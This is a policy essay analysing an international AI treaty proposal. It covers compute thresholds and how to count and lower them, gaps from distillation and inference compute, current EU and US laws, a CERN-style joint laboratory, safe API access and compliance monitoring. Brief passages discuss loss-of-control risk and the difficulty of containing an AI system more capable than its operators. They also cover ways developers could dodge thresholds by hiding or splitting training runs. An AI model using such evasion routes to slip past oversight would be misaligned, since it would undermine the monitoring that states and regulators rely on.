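A global compute threshold would be a number of FLOP written into a treaty, together with a rule for anyone who wants to train a model with more. Bilge's group specified neither, but they did ask for a procedure to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Setting a threshold is the easier task, and several legislatures have since written one into law. Lowering it is much harder because, on recent estimates of algorithmic progress, the rule could within a few years cover training runs that a small company or even a hobbyist could carry out.

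### Cap or trigger

The letter's wording could mean either a cap, which forbids training above the threshold, or a trigger, which only adds duties above it. One early reader asked online whether "threshold" meant a maximum, and the person who had shared the letter could say only that they interpreted it that way.

If the threshold triggered a safety review, each state would need a law requiring developers to estimate the compute of a planned training run and report it if it is large enough. Each state would also need an office with staff who can judge the safety evidence and, for the review to have much effect, the power to stop a run. Other states would have to trust that office's judgement. This is a familiar kind of regulation, similar to the licensing of medicines, and a high threshold would affect only a handful of companies.

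*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a cap on training compute would require of states. They would ban training above the threshold and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites, and install monitoring that could distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. They would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, and let rival states check all of this.

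Barnett argues that governments need largely the same measures to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because in each case they must be able to see what training happens within their borders. This is right if crossing the threshold triggers a strict review, since a developer who expected to fail would have a reason to hide the training run. The argument is less convincing if developers only have to report the run, and Barnett accepts that governments content with much lower assurance would have less use for these measures.

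One practical advantage of a cap is that officials need to know only how much compute a developer used, while a safety review requires them to decide whether a model is safe. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to prove that a very capable model was safe, so if regulators had taken Bengio's phrase "demonstrably safe" literally, his trigger might have acted as a cap for the largest models.

Later proposals were more explicit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Wasil, has a ban as its main provision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit where Barnett works, proposes an agreement that combines the two rules, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP.

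### Counting the compute

Either rule depends on a count that different countries would carry out in the same way. For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is the formula given earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so

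6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3. It falls between the 10^25 threshold in European law and the 10^26 threshold in California law, so the two places treat the same model differently.

The estimate needs more care with a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only active parameters are counted and 6 × 10^25 if all of them are. The smaller figure is correct because the computation for each token uses only the active parameters. But a treaty that gave the formula without saying which parameters to count would leave room for dispute, since the two results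 differ by a factor of 18 and fall on opposite sides of 10^25.

Someone who does not know a model's design can estimate its compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually reach. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. That implies about 10^15 operations per second for each chip, which is optimistic because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The roughly 31 million chip-hours that Meta reported for the Llama model imply about a third of that speed.

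A harder problem is deciding what counts as training. Developers used to put nearly all the compute into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now follow it with substantial reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. They may also use one model to write training material for another. The letter's phrase about compute "used to train any given AI model" most naturally covers every stage of a model's training. It leaves unclear whether a company that builds on another company's model must count the compute already used to train it. If that compute doesn't count, two companies could each stay below the threshold and together produce a model above it.

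Regulators have so far largely trusted the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking them. A treaty between rivals could hardly rely on unverified reports.

### Why regulate compute?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of regulating compute instead of dangerous abilities, despite these difficulties. It was published less than four months after the letter, and Bengio was one of its 19 authors. It compares compute with the other main technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and concludes that compute is much easier for a government to control.

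The argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because a large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from someone, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can share it for free. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure and report it. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, including chip design and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits, so governments would have relatively few places to watch if they wanted to track new chips.

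Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training. MIRI stresses this because a model that proves dangerous in testing may already be impossible to contain. An early estimate matters more for a cap than for a trigger, because the safety review that a trigger sets off could happen before or after training.

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose private information and commercial secrets, and that controls on compute could concentrate power in whoever runs them. They recommend leaving small-scale AI computing unregulated, which would spare most researchers and businesses. They also list algorithmic progress among the limits of the approach. As algorithms improve, small-scale computing can do what once took a large data centre, and a procedure for lowering the threshold would extend regulation to it.

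### Lowering the threshold

To hold capability constant, the treaty's threshold would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ r^t

Suppose the treaty's threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and must fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, it would be 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is close to the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

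A common choice for r is 3. The best-known source for this value is a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still cites this result.

Several more recent estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the current rate at around 10 times a year, counting all stages of training. He gave an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times and cautioned that this was a rough guess. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by giving some levels of capability more weight than others, while the median across those levels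 is 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median near 10, using a method its authors call "quite unreliable".

These disagreements would matter a great deal to a treaty because the error compounds. The table starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and uses MIRI's optimistic speed for the H100. At that speed, a 100-day run at the starting threshold takes about 1,170 chips.

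| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after three years | Hardware for a run at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's interval) | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 150 chips for 100 days |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | About 43 chips for 100 days |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10^22 FLOP | One chip for about four months |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's interval) | 8 × 10^19 FLOP | One chip for less than a day |

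At the speed Meta achieved, each run would need about three times as much hardware, which makes little difference. The two ends of Ho's interval differ by a factor of more than 15,000 after three years. If negotiators wrote a fixed rate of decline into the treaty, they could easily ban student projects or permit models far beyond what they intended.

Even at the slower rates, the treaty would cover more and more people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. A dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Cheaper chips do not change the threshold, which is a count of operations, but they let more people afford to cross it. MIRI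 estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and chips keep improving at the recent rate, somebody could reach the same capability after three years for about $11,000. With Ho's tenfold annual fall, the price would be about $300.

By then, a trigger would require a regulator to review the work of universities, start-ups and perhaps individuals. A cap would forbid some of that work, and inspectors would have to look for single machines. Barnett expects compute-based controls to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for instance if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He proposes restricting research into better algorithms, and thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

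The letter's signatories did not ask for restrictions on research. Without them, the lowering procedure works for a time, perhaps several years if the slower estimates are right, and then fails. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than a limit on large data centres, and I doubt that all the signatories would have accepted them.

The threshold could fall more slowly if algorithmic progress mostly helps large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at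 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, small runs have gained less than the headline rates suggest, and a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the progress that requires lowering the threshold.

That would help a cap work, but the evidence is thin. The researchers ran experiments up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, a hundred thousand times as much compute. Ho also suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, which may help small models as much as large ones.

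The treaty's scientists could regularly test the best models trained just below the threshold and recommend lowering it when those models came too close to a dangerous ability. This would probably be more sensible than using a formula. The recommendation would always come somewhat late, since the models would already exist. States would also need to agree in advance on who decides whether to lower the threshold. If every party had to consent to each reduction, a country whose companies were working just under the threshold could block it.

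### Objections to using compute

Algorithmic progress would be manageable if compute were otherwise a good guide to danger, but Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that it is a poor one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view as that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that a model trained with more compute is not always riskier. Researchers found the scaling laws that link compute to performance by fitting curves to past experiments, and no theory guarantees that these laws will hold for the next model.

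MIRI, which wants a strict cap, concedes most of this. Even an accurate forecast of a model's error would not show whether the model could, for example, design a pathogen, and the scaling laws assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of changes in these with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

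MIRI replies that uncertainty is a reason for a low threshold. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so MIRI suggests setting the limit well below the compute used to train existing models, which have not caused a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument for anyone who thinks the possible harm is extreme. It also means giving up many useful models that would have been safe, and MIRI acknowledges that too low a threshold would forgo a huge amount of value.

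Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors with Sastry, took a more moderate position with Leonie Koessler in 2024. They recommended using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* starts from the same need for a law to pick out the models that warrant attention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, but explains that regulators keep choosing imperfect proxies because they are often easier to administer and companies can predict whether a rule will apply to them.

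I think this is a good defence of a trigger. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on a review before the regulator allows it. It is a weak defence of a cap, which has no second stage. A harmless model above the cap stays illegal, and the developer has no chance to show it is harmless. So someone who accepts Hooker's criticism can still support the rule Bengio described in the press release, but has much less reason to support a hard limit.

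A filter can also miss dangerous models, and changes in how developers build AI have made this more likely. In 2023, developers usually improved their models by doing more pre-training. But according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is everything that follows pre-training, including reinforcement learning. A cap between the two models' compute levels would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

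That case is a weaker objection to a compute threshold than it looks. A treaty can count post-training compute, as California does, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. The training compute of leading language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so the link between compute and capabilities has weakened.

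Compute used after training is harder to deal with. A "reasoning" model often does better if it works through a problem at length before it answers, or tries many answers and picks the best. The compute used to run a model, called inference compute, does not count towards a training threshold. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model did more work on each answer.

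Work cited in *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that developers can make up for a ten- to hundredfold cut in training compute by using roughly ten times the inference compute. At that rate, a developer who cut training compute by a factor of 100 would need 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. That would discourage a company with millions of users, but would be less of an obstacle to a government or criminal group that needed a few very good answers. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which a cap would already have put under monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

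Some researchers would include inference in the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests, as an imperfect approximation, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This sum would probably describe a model's abilities better than training compute alone. But users decide how long a model runs, often months after its release, so a regulator could not apply the sum before training, and the treaty would lose the early warning that made compute an attractive measure.

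The third problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's ability using far less compute. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a language model called BERT for about 3 per cent of the compute. Such a student could easily fall below a threshold that its teacher had crossed. One solution is to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but this works only if the developer discloses that it used a teacher.

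A cap handles distillation better than a trigger does because nobody could lawfully train a new teacher model above the limit, though existing teachers would remain. By late 2026, developers had already trained many models with far more than 10^25 FLOP, and some companies had published theirs for anyone to download. Far fewer such models existed in October 2023. If a treaty began today at that threshold, negotiators would have to decide what to do about students of the existing models.

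Experts have not settled how much regulators should rely on compute. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked participants about 98 statements. They generally agreed that regulators should use different types of threshold for different purposes, but they were divided on the role of training compute.

### Thresholds in law

Governments adopted compute thresholds anyway. On 30 October 2023, the date of the letter's press release, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the US government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, presumably because a small specialised model could still help someone make a pathogen. The order also covered large computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but three other thresholds had become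 law by December 2026.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Public transparency and incident reports; safety frameworks from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
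| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations for most models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

All four thresholds trigger duties, and a company may train a model with 10^27 FLOP in any of these places as long as it carries out those duties. Ansari also notes that the European law and the American order impose no obligations based on the amount of inference compute.

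The European rule comes closest to the first filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel, so it can reach a distilled model with a low compute count. California and New York tie their main duties to revenue as well as compute. A developer has to publish a safety framework only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. This spares small companies, but the letter's procedure for lowering the threshold would be designed to catch a small company with an efficient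 method.

None of these laws lowers its threshold automatically. California's technology department must review the definitions each year and recommend changes. The European Commission can amend its figure, though Ansari notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. The pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

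The letter would lower the threshold over time rather than raise it, because its purpose is different. European officials want to concentrate on the most advanced models of the day, and as developers use more compute, a fixed threshold catches models that are no longer near the front. Bilge's group wanted to stop capabilities from rising unchecked past a certain level, whoever reached it and however little compute they used. Three years of the letter's procedure, at the older threefold annual rate, would have cut the 2023 European figure to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of what Erben and colleagues recommend.

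## What would the joint laboratory and the safe APIs do?

A compute threshold only restricts what developers can do. The letter offered states two things in return: a joint laboratory for shared research on making AI safe, and safe APIs for using models that stay within safe limits. Bilge's group gave each proposal one sentence and did not settle whether the laboratory would build powerful models of its own or who would decide that a model is safe.

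### Two jobs under one roof

In *Urging an International AI Treaty*, the signatories gave the laboratory two tasks. Its members would pool resources, expertise and knowledge for AI safety, and it would also be "a cooperative platform for safe AI development". (The draft treaty calls its own version the Joint AI Safety Laboratory.)

Safety researchers would test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, and write standard tests for regulators. They could publish most of this work, since a better test for deception, for example, would be widely useful and pose little risk. They could also do much of it on models built by others.

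Developing AI takes a different kind of institution. The laboratory would need a very large cluster of chips and engineers who know how to train models on it. Anyone who copied the resulting file of parameters, known as the model's weights, could run the model. The laboratory would therefore need guarded buildings, isolated networks, background checks and rules about who may use the model. A researcher from a rival state, who would be welcome at an institute that studied safety, would be a security problem at one that built frontier models.

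The two kinds of work overlap. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI from human preferences, partly as safety research, and five years later OpenAI used the technique to make ChatGPT. A laboratory that published all its safety work could accidentally speed up the race. The overlap is also the best reason for combining the tasks, because people who study how to control capable systems need access to them.

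### How far the CERN comparison goes

Twelve states founded CERN, near Geneva, in 1954, and it had 23 members when the letter appeared. In 2024, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, examined how well CERN's design would carry over to AI.

CERN was created by a treaty, as an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunities and direct funding from governments. Chatham House argues that this gives it more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. Each member state has two delegates on CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but only one vote. An AI safety laboratory would probably need this independence more than a physics laboratory does, because its staff might have to report that a member state's leading company had built something dangerous.

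Getting such a treaty would be hard. CERN's founders were all western European neighbours except Yugoslavia, whereas most leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Sastry and colleagues point out that rivals have shared large scientific projects before. CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and the United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. Unlike either project, though, a laboratory that trained the world's strongest models might offer its members much of a military advantage.

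Steady public funding suits physics, where one machine can produce results for decades. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's Large Hadron Collider over about ten years. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the members would have to keep paying for new ones. But they could start small because chips and servers are modular, and Chatham House thinks an AI laboratory could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects.

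The comparison with CERN is weakest on shared equipment. No university could build its own collider, so physicists had to come to CERN. In AI, companies already own the large machines and the best models. Unless the laboratory trained frontier models itself, it would depend on those companies for access to their models and for details of data and design, much of which they would rather keep private. A law requiring them to share might help safety research more than a large computing budget. Chatham House also raises the possibility that researchers do their best safety work inside the companies, close to the systems they study.

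CERN publishes its results, and its founding convention keeps it out of military work. That is easy enough in particle physics, where discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no known harmful use. An AI laboratory could also publish benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias, all of which companies may undersupply because they bring little profit. It would have to withhold the weights of a dangerous model and any reliable method of getting past a model's safeguards.

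Even a good laboratory would address only some of the risks in the letter. Chatham House notes that AI safety is partly a question of values, and that some harms appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose. This limit matters most for the systemic risks, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Many plans with one name

Four months after the letter, Sastry and colleagues separated three projects that people had been calling a "CERN for AI". A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most capable models, aiming to do so safely and for widely shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would try to understand and control how AI systems behave. The letter's proposal is also called a "CERN for AI Safety", but its "safe AI development" could extend to training frontier models.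 It includes no public-benefit research.

The idea of a joint laboratory began as a plan for faster progress. In July 2017, Gary Marcus argued in the New York Times that AI was stuck, with university laboratories too small for the hardest problems and company laboratories too tied to commercial goals. He suggested an international effort modeled on CERN, perhaps to teach machines to read. By October 2023, machines could read fairly well, and Marcus cited trust in AI rather than faster progress as the reason in his statement for PRWeb.

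European politicians later took up the phrase for reasons closer to those of 2017. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, then estimated that a serious version would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is at least €10 billion a year, compared with CERN's annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs, but it is still much less than the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

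Most of the money would buy compute. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, put the requirement at about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", on at most five linked campuses. Nvidia rates each superchip at roughly 5 × 10^15 operations per second. If all of them ran at a third of that speed for 100 days, they would perform

200,000 × (1.7 × 10^15) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP

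This is nearly 300 times the threshold in European law. The same machines would pass 10^24 FLOP, the cap that MIRI proposes, in about 50 minutes. Under a treaty with a cap that low, a laboratory on this scale would need an exemption to do the work it was built for.

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) give the fullest design in *Building CERN for AI*. They split the work into two tracks to handle the conflict between openness and secrecy. Programme directors would fund and coordinate outside teams in universities and companies, following the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration and tight security. A board of member states would have ultimate control, advised by two expert boards, one on whether the work fits the mission and one on scaling up and deploying models. They favour setting up the laboratory as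 a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already allows, so member states would not need to negotiate a new treaty.

The founding members would be EU and neighbouring states plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, but not the United States or China. Leaving those two out makes the laboratory easier to create. But the laboratory would add another competitor, though perhaps a more careful one, and could not restrain the countries in the lead, which is what Bilge's group wanted from a treaty.

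The laboratory Europe has created so far is smaller. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), it is a non-profit to which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is about a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary.

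EFAI appears to have grown out of an earlier Franco-German plan, the European Frontier AI Initiative, due to start in early 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed that plan's ambition but listed its mission, security and governance among the things still to get right. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early research priorities as reinforcement learning, AI agents, physical AI and "world models", which predict how an environment will respond to an action. All of these are meant to make AI more capable, although safety work could accompany them.

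Von der Leyen has also compared the Commission's planned "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, to CERN. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the call for bids in July. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns on lobbying, describes the call as part of a €30 billion effort to rely less on American and Chinese computing. A data centre with many tenants has no common research programme, so the comparison fits only the shared equipment. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* similarly complains that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN name.

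By 2026, some people who wanted a treaty had turned against the idea of a joint laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a mid-2026 essay, cites the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which counted 14 proposals and three existing projects that had used the label. The essay mainly argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. It says that merging the leading companies and pausing development would do a great deal, but that their chief executives would never agree. It recommends an international agreement on red lines, followed by a body to verify it. The argument assumes that safety lacks enforcement and political will rather than research, so anyone who thinks the technical problems are far from solved has less reason to accept the conclusion. Still, the European projects have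 so far gone much as the essay would predict.

### Should the laboratory be exempt from the limit?

A laboratory that only studied other people's models could operate under almost any threshold. One that built its own models could also operate under a threshold that triggered a safety review, by going through the same review as everyone else. The dispute is over whether it could operate under a cap. The signatories wanted thresholds for "any given AI model", which read literally includes the laboratory's models, but they did not address whether the laboratory would be exempt.

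Miotti and Wasil argued for an exemption that October. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only place allowed to train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) MAGIC's staff would have security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. They would build more powerful systems only once researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe.

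Supporters of an exemption think it would remove the race while letting research continue. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, explains why one project might be safer than several. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher may now work for different competitors, so each helps only one company. A merged project could use both. If it were far enough ahead, it could also stop for months to fix a safety problem without worrying that a reckless rival would overtake it.

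In Brundage's plan, the members would first develop secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to scale AI safely, and only then build systems well beyond human intelligence and distribute smaller versions of them. Security comes first because thieves could otherwise take whatever the members had pooled. Brundage says the weights must be kept secret, but that secrecy about the project itself would make other countries suspect an attempt to race ahead.

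Sastry and colleagues add that countries could build trust by raising their contributions step by step, each matching the others. As the sums grew, it would become less likely that any member was secretly funding a project of similar size, and a member with safety concerns could hold back its next payment.

Critics reply that a training run that is too dangerous does not become safe because of who conducts it. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is harmless, countries will also want exemptions for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, an international laboratory should not exceed it either. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that lets a privileged group build what no one else may. The treaty text that Miotti and Wasil drafted does not include an exemption for the laboratory.

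This objection is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. The danger of misuse depends heavily on who holds a model, so a secure laboratory with no customers would greatly reduce it. The danger of losing control depends much more on the system itself. Governments let a few high-security laboratories handle lethal viruses because people know how to contain a virus. In 2023, nobody had shown that they could contain an AI system more capable than its operators, and the case for an exemption is weak until somebody does. Careful builders would still be less likely to make mistakes than hurried ones, so the critics go too far if they mean that the builder makes no difference.

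*Article IV*, a later proposal on the website If Anyone Builds It, would allow exceptions for particular activities rather than permanently exempt a laboratory. It comes from a model agreement with the same thresholds as MIRI's. A two-thirds majority of an executive council could authorise activities such as safety evaluations or medical technology, and some of those permissions could cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP under an international agency's supervision. This seems better than a standing exemption because supporters would have to make their case each time, but it also gives the council a great deal of power.

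Any joint laboratory that trains frontier models could hold too much power. Sastry and colleagues warn that creating one could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history and, in the worst case, could help an oppressive government monopolise the technology. They found no agreement on how to govern such a laboratory.

### What an API gives and withholds

When someone uses a model through an API, the weights never leave the provider's computers.

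| What a user may want | With API access | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, code or translations | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the safeguards by retraining | Only as far as the provider permits | Yes |
| Studying the model's internal workings | Usually no | Yes |
| Privacy from the provider | Only if the provider keeps no records | Yes |
| Continued use if relations break down | No | Yes |

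An API is safer than publishing a model mostly because of these restrictions. The provider can refuse a request for help with a pathogen, notice a suspicious pattern of use, and withdraw the model if somebody discovers a dangerous ability. The protection isn't complete, because users can train their own model on the API's answers.

Bilge's group wanted safe APIs "to reduce incentives towards a dangerous race". A government that can already use a good model for its hospitals, schools and businesses has less reason to spend billions building its own or to break a treaty that forbids it to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) sets out a stricter version of this arrangement. A joint laboratory would do all frontier training and share its models under an international agency's supervision, and only countries that accepted verifiable rules could import large numbers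 of AI chips.

A rough calculation shows when the bargain would hold. Let V be the value to a state of a model's civilian uses, C the cost of building its own model, p the chance that foreign access will last, and M the value of whatever the API does not allow. Building a model is worth V + M − C to the state, while relying on the API is worth pV. The API is the better choice when

C > (1 − p)V + M

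A state should use the API only if building would cost more than the expected loss from a cut-off plus the value of the prohibited uses. Suppose building would cost €30 billion and a cut-off would lose the state €100 billion. If access has a 90 per cent chance of lasting and the prohibited uses are worth nothing to the state, the expected loss is €10 billion and the state should use the API. If the chance falls to 65 per cent, the expected loss rises to €35 billion and the state should build. It should also build if the chance is 90 per cent but the prohibited uses are worth €25 billion, because the total is again €35 billion.

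Military uses are the main part of M. A defence ministry will not send its war plans to a foreign server, and the operator of a safe API would presumably refuse to help with weapons anyway. An API would therefore be least attractive to the governments that most need to be kept out of a race. C also falls as better algorithms and chips let a state build a given model for less, so the same offer of access becomes less persuasive every year.

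European governments and businesses have had access to American models through commercial APIs for years, yet they are paying for EFAI and the gigafactories expressly to depend less on foreign providers. This suggests that ordinary API access is not enough to stop them from seeking alternatives, though access under a treaty could be more dependable than a contract with a company.

A treaty could make access harder to revoke. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint laboratory might transfer a model's weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, so that each could run its own API. A foreign government could no longer switch the service off, but the laboratory could not easily withdraw a model that proved dangerous, and every licensed site would need extremely strong security against theft.

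States have faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons, so that they have less need to enrich their own. The reserve has been available since 2019 but has not led Iran to give up enrichment. Guaranteed supply is probably best at discouraging enrichment in countries that want only the fuel.

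### Who decides that a model is safe?

The offer also depends on someone certifying the models, but the signatories did not say who. They referred to capabilities "held within estimated safe limits", so someone would have to estimate those limits. If developers did, they would be judging their own products. National regulators might be lenient with domestic companies and strict with foreign ones. The joint laboratory would have the expertise, but if it also built the models, it would have the same conflict of interest as a company. The compliance commission would be more independent, but its only role in the letter is to monitor the treaty.

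Whoever certified a model would also need to know what the certificate covered. A model that is harmless when it only answers questions may be dangerous when it can run software or order chemicals, and users often find abilities testers missed. A certificate would probably have to name the permitted tools and lapse whenever the developer changed the model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications, which avoids part of this difficulty. When millions of people already use a model, regulators can judge it partly by its record, which is better evidence than a laboratory estimate. But a promise of continued access to existing models gives a state little that it did not already have.

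## Who would check compliance, and what would follow a breach?

*Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a commission whose only task is "monitoring treaty compliance". The signatories did not give it the right to enter buildings, the power to rule that a country had broken the treaty, or any penalties to impose. Unlike the draft treaty, the letter does not formally name its commission. With existing methods, such a body could check large data centres that countries declare, but it could not reliably find small hidden ones. No existing institution could punish the United States or China against its will.

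The press release carried by PRWeb makes a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is helpful because the nuclear system has four steps. A state declares what it has, inspectors check the declaration, a political body decides whether the state has broken its obligations, and some consequence follows. Monitoring covers only the first two steps.

### How the nuclear system works

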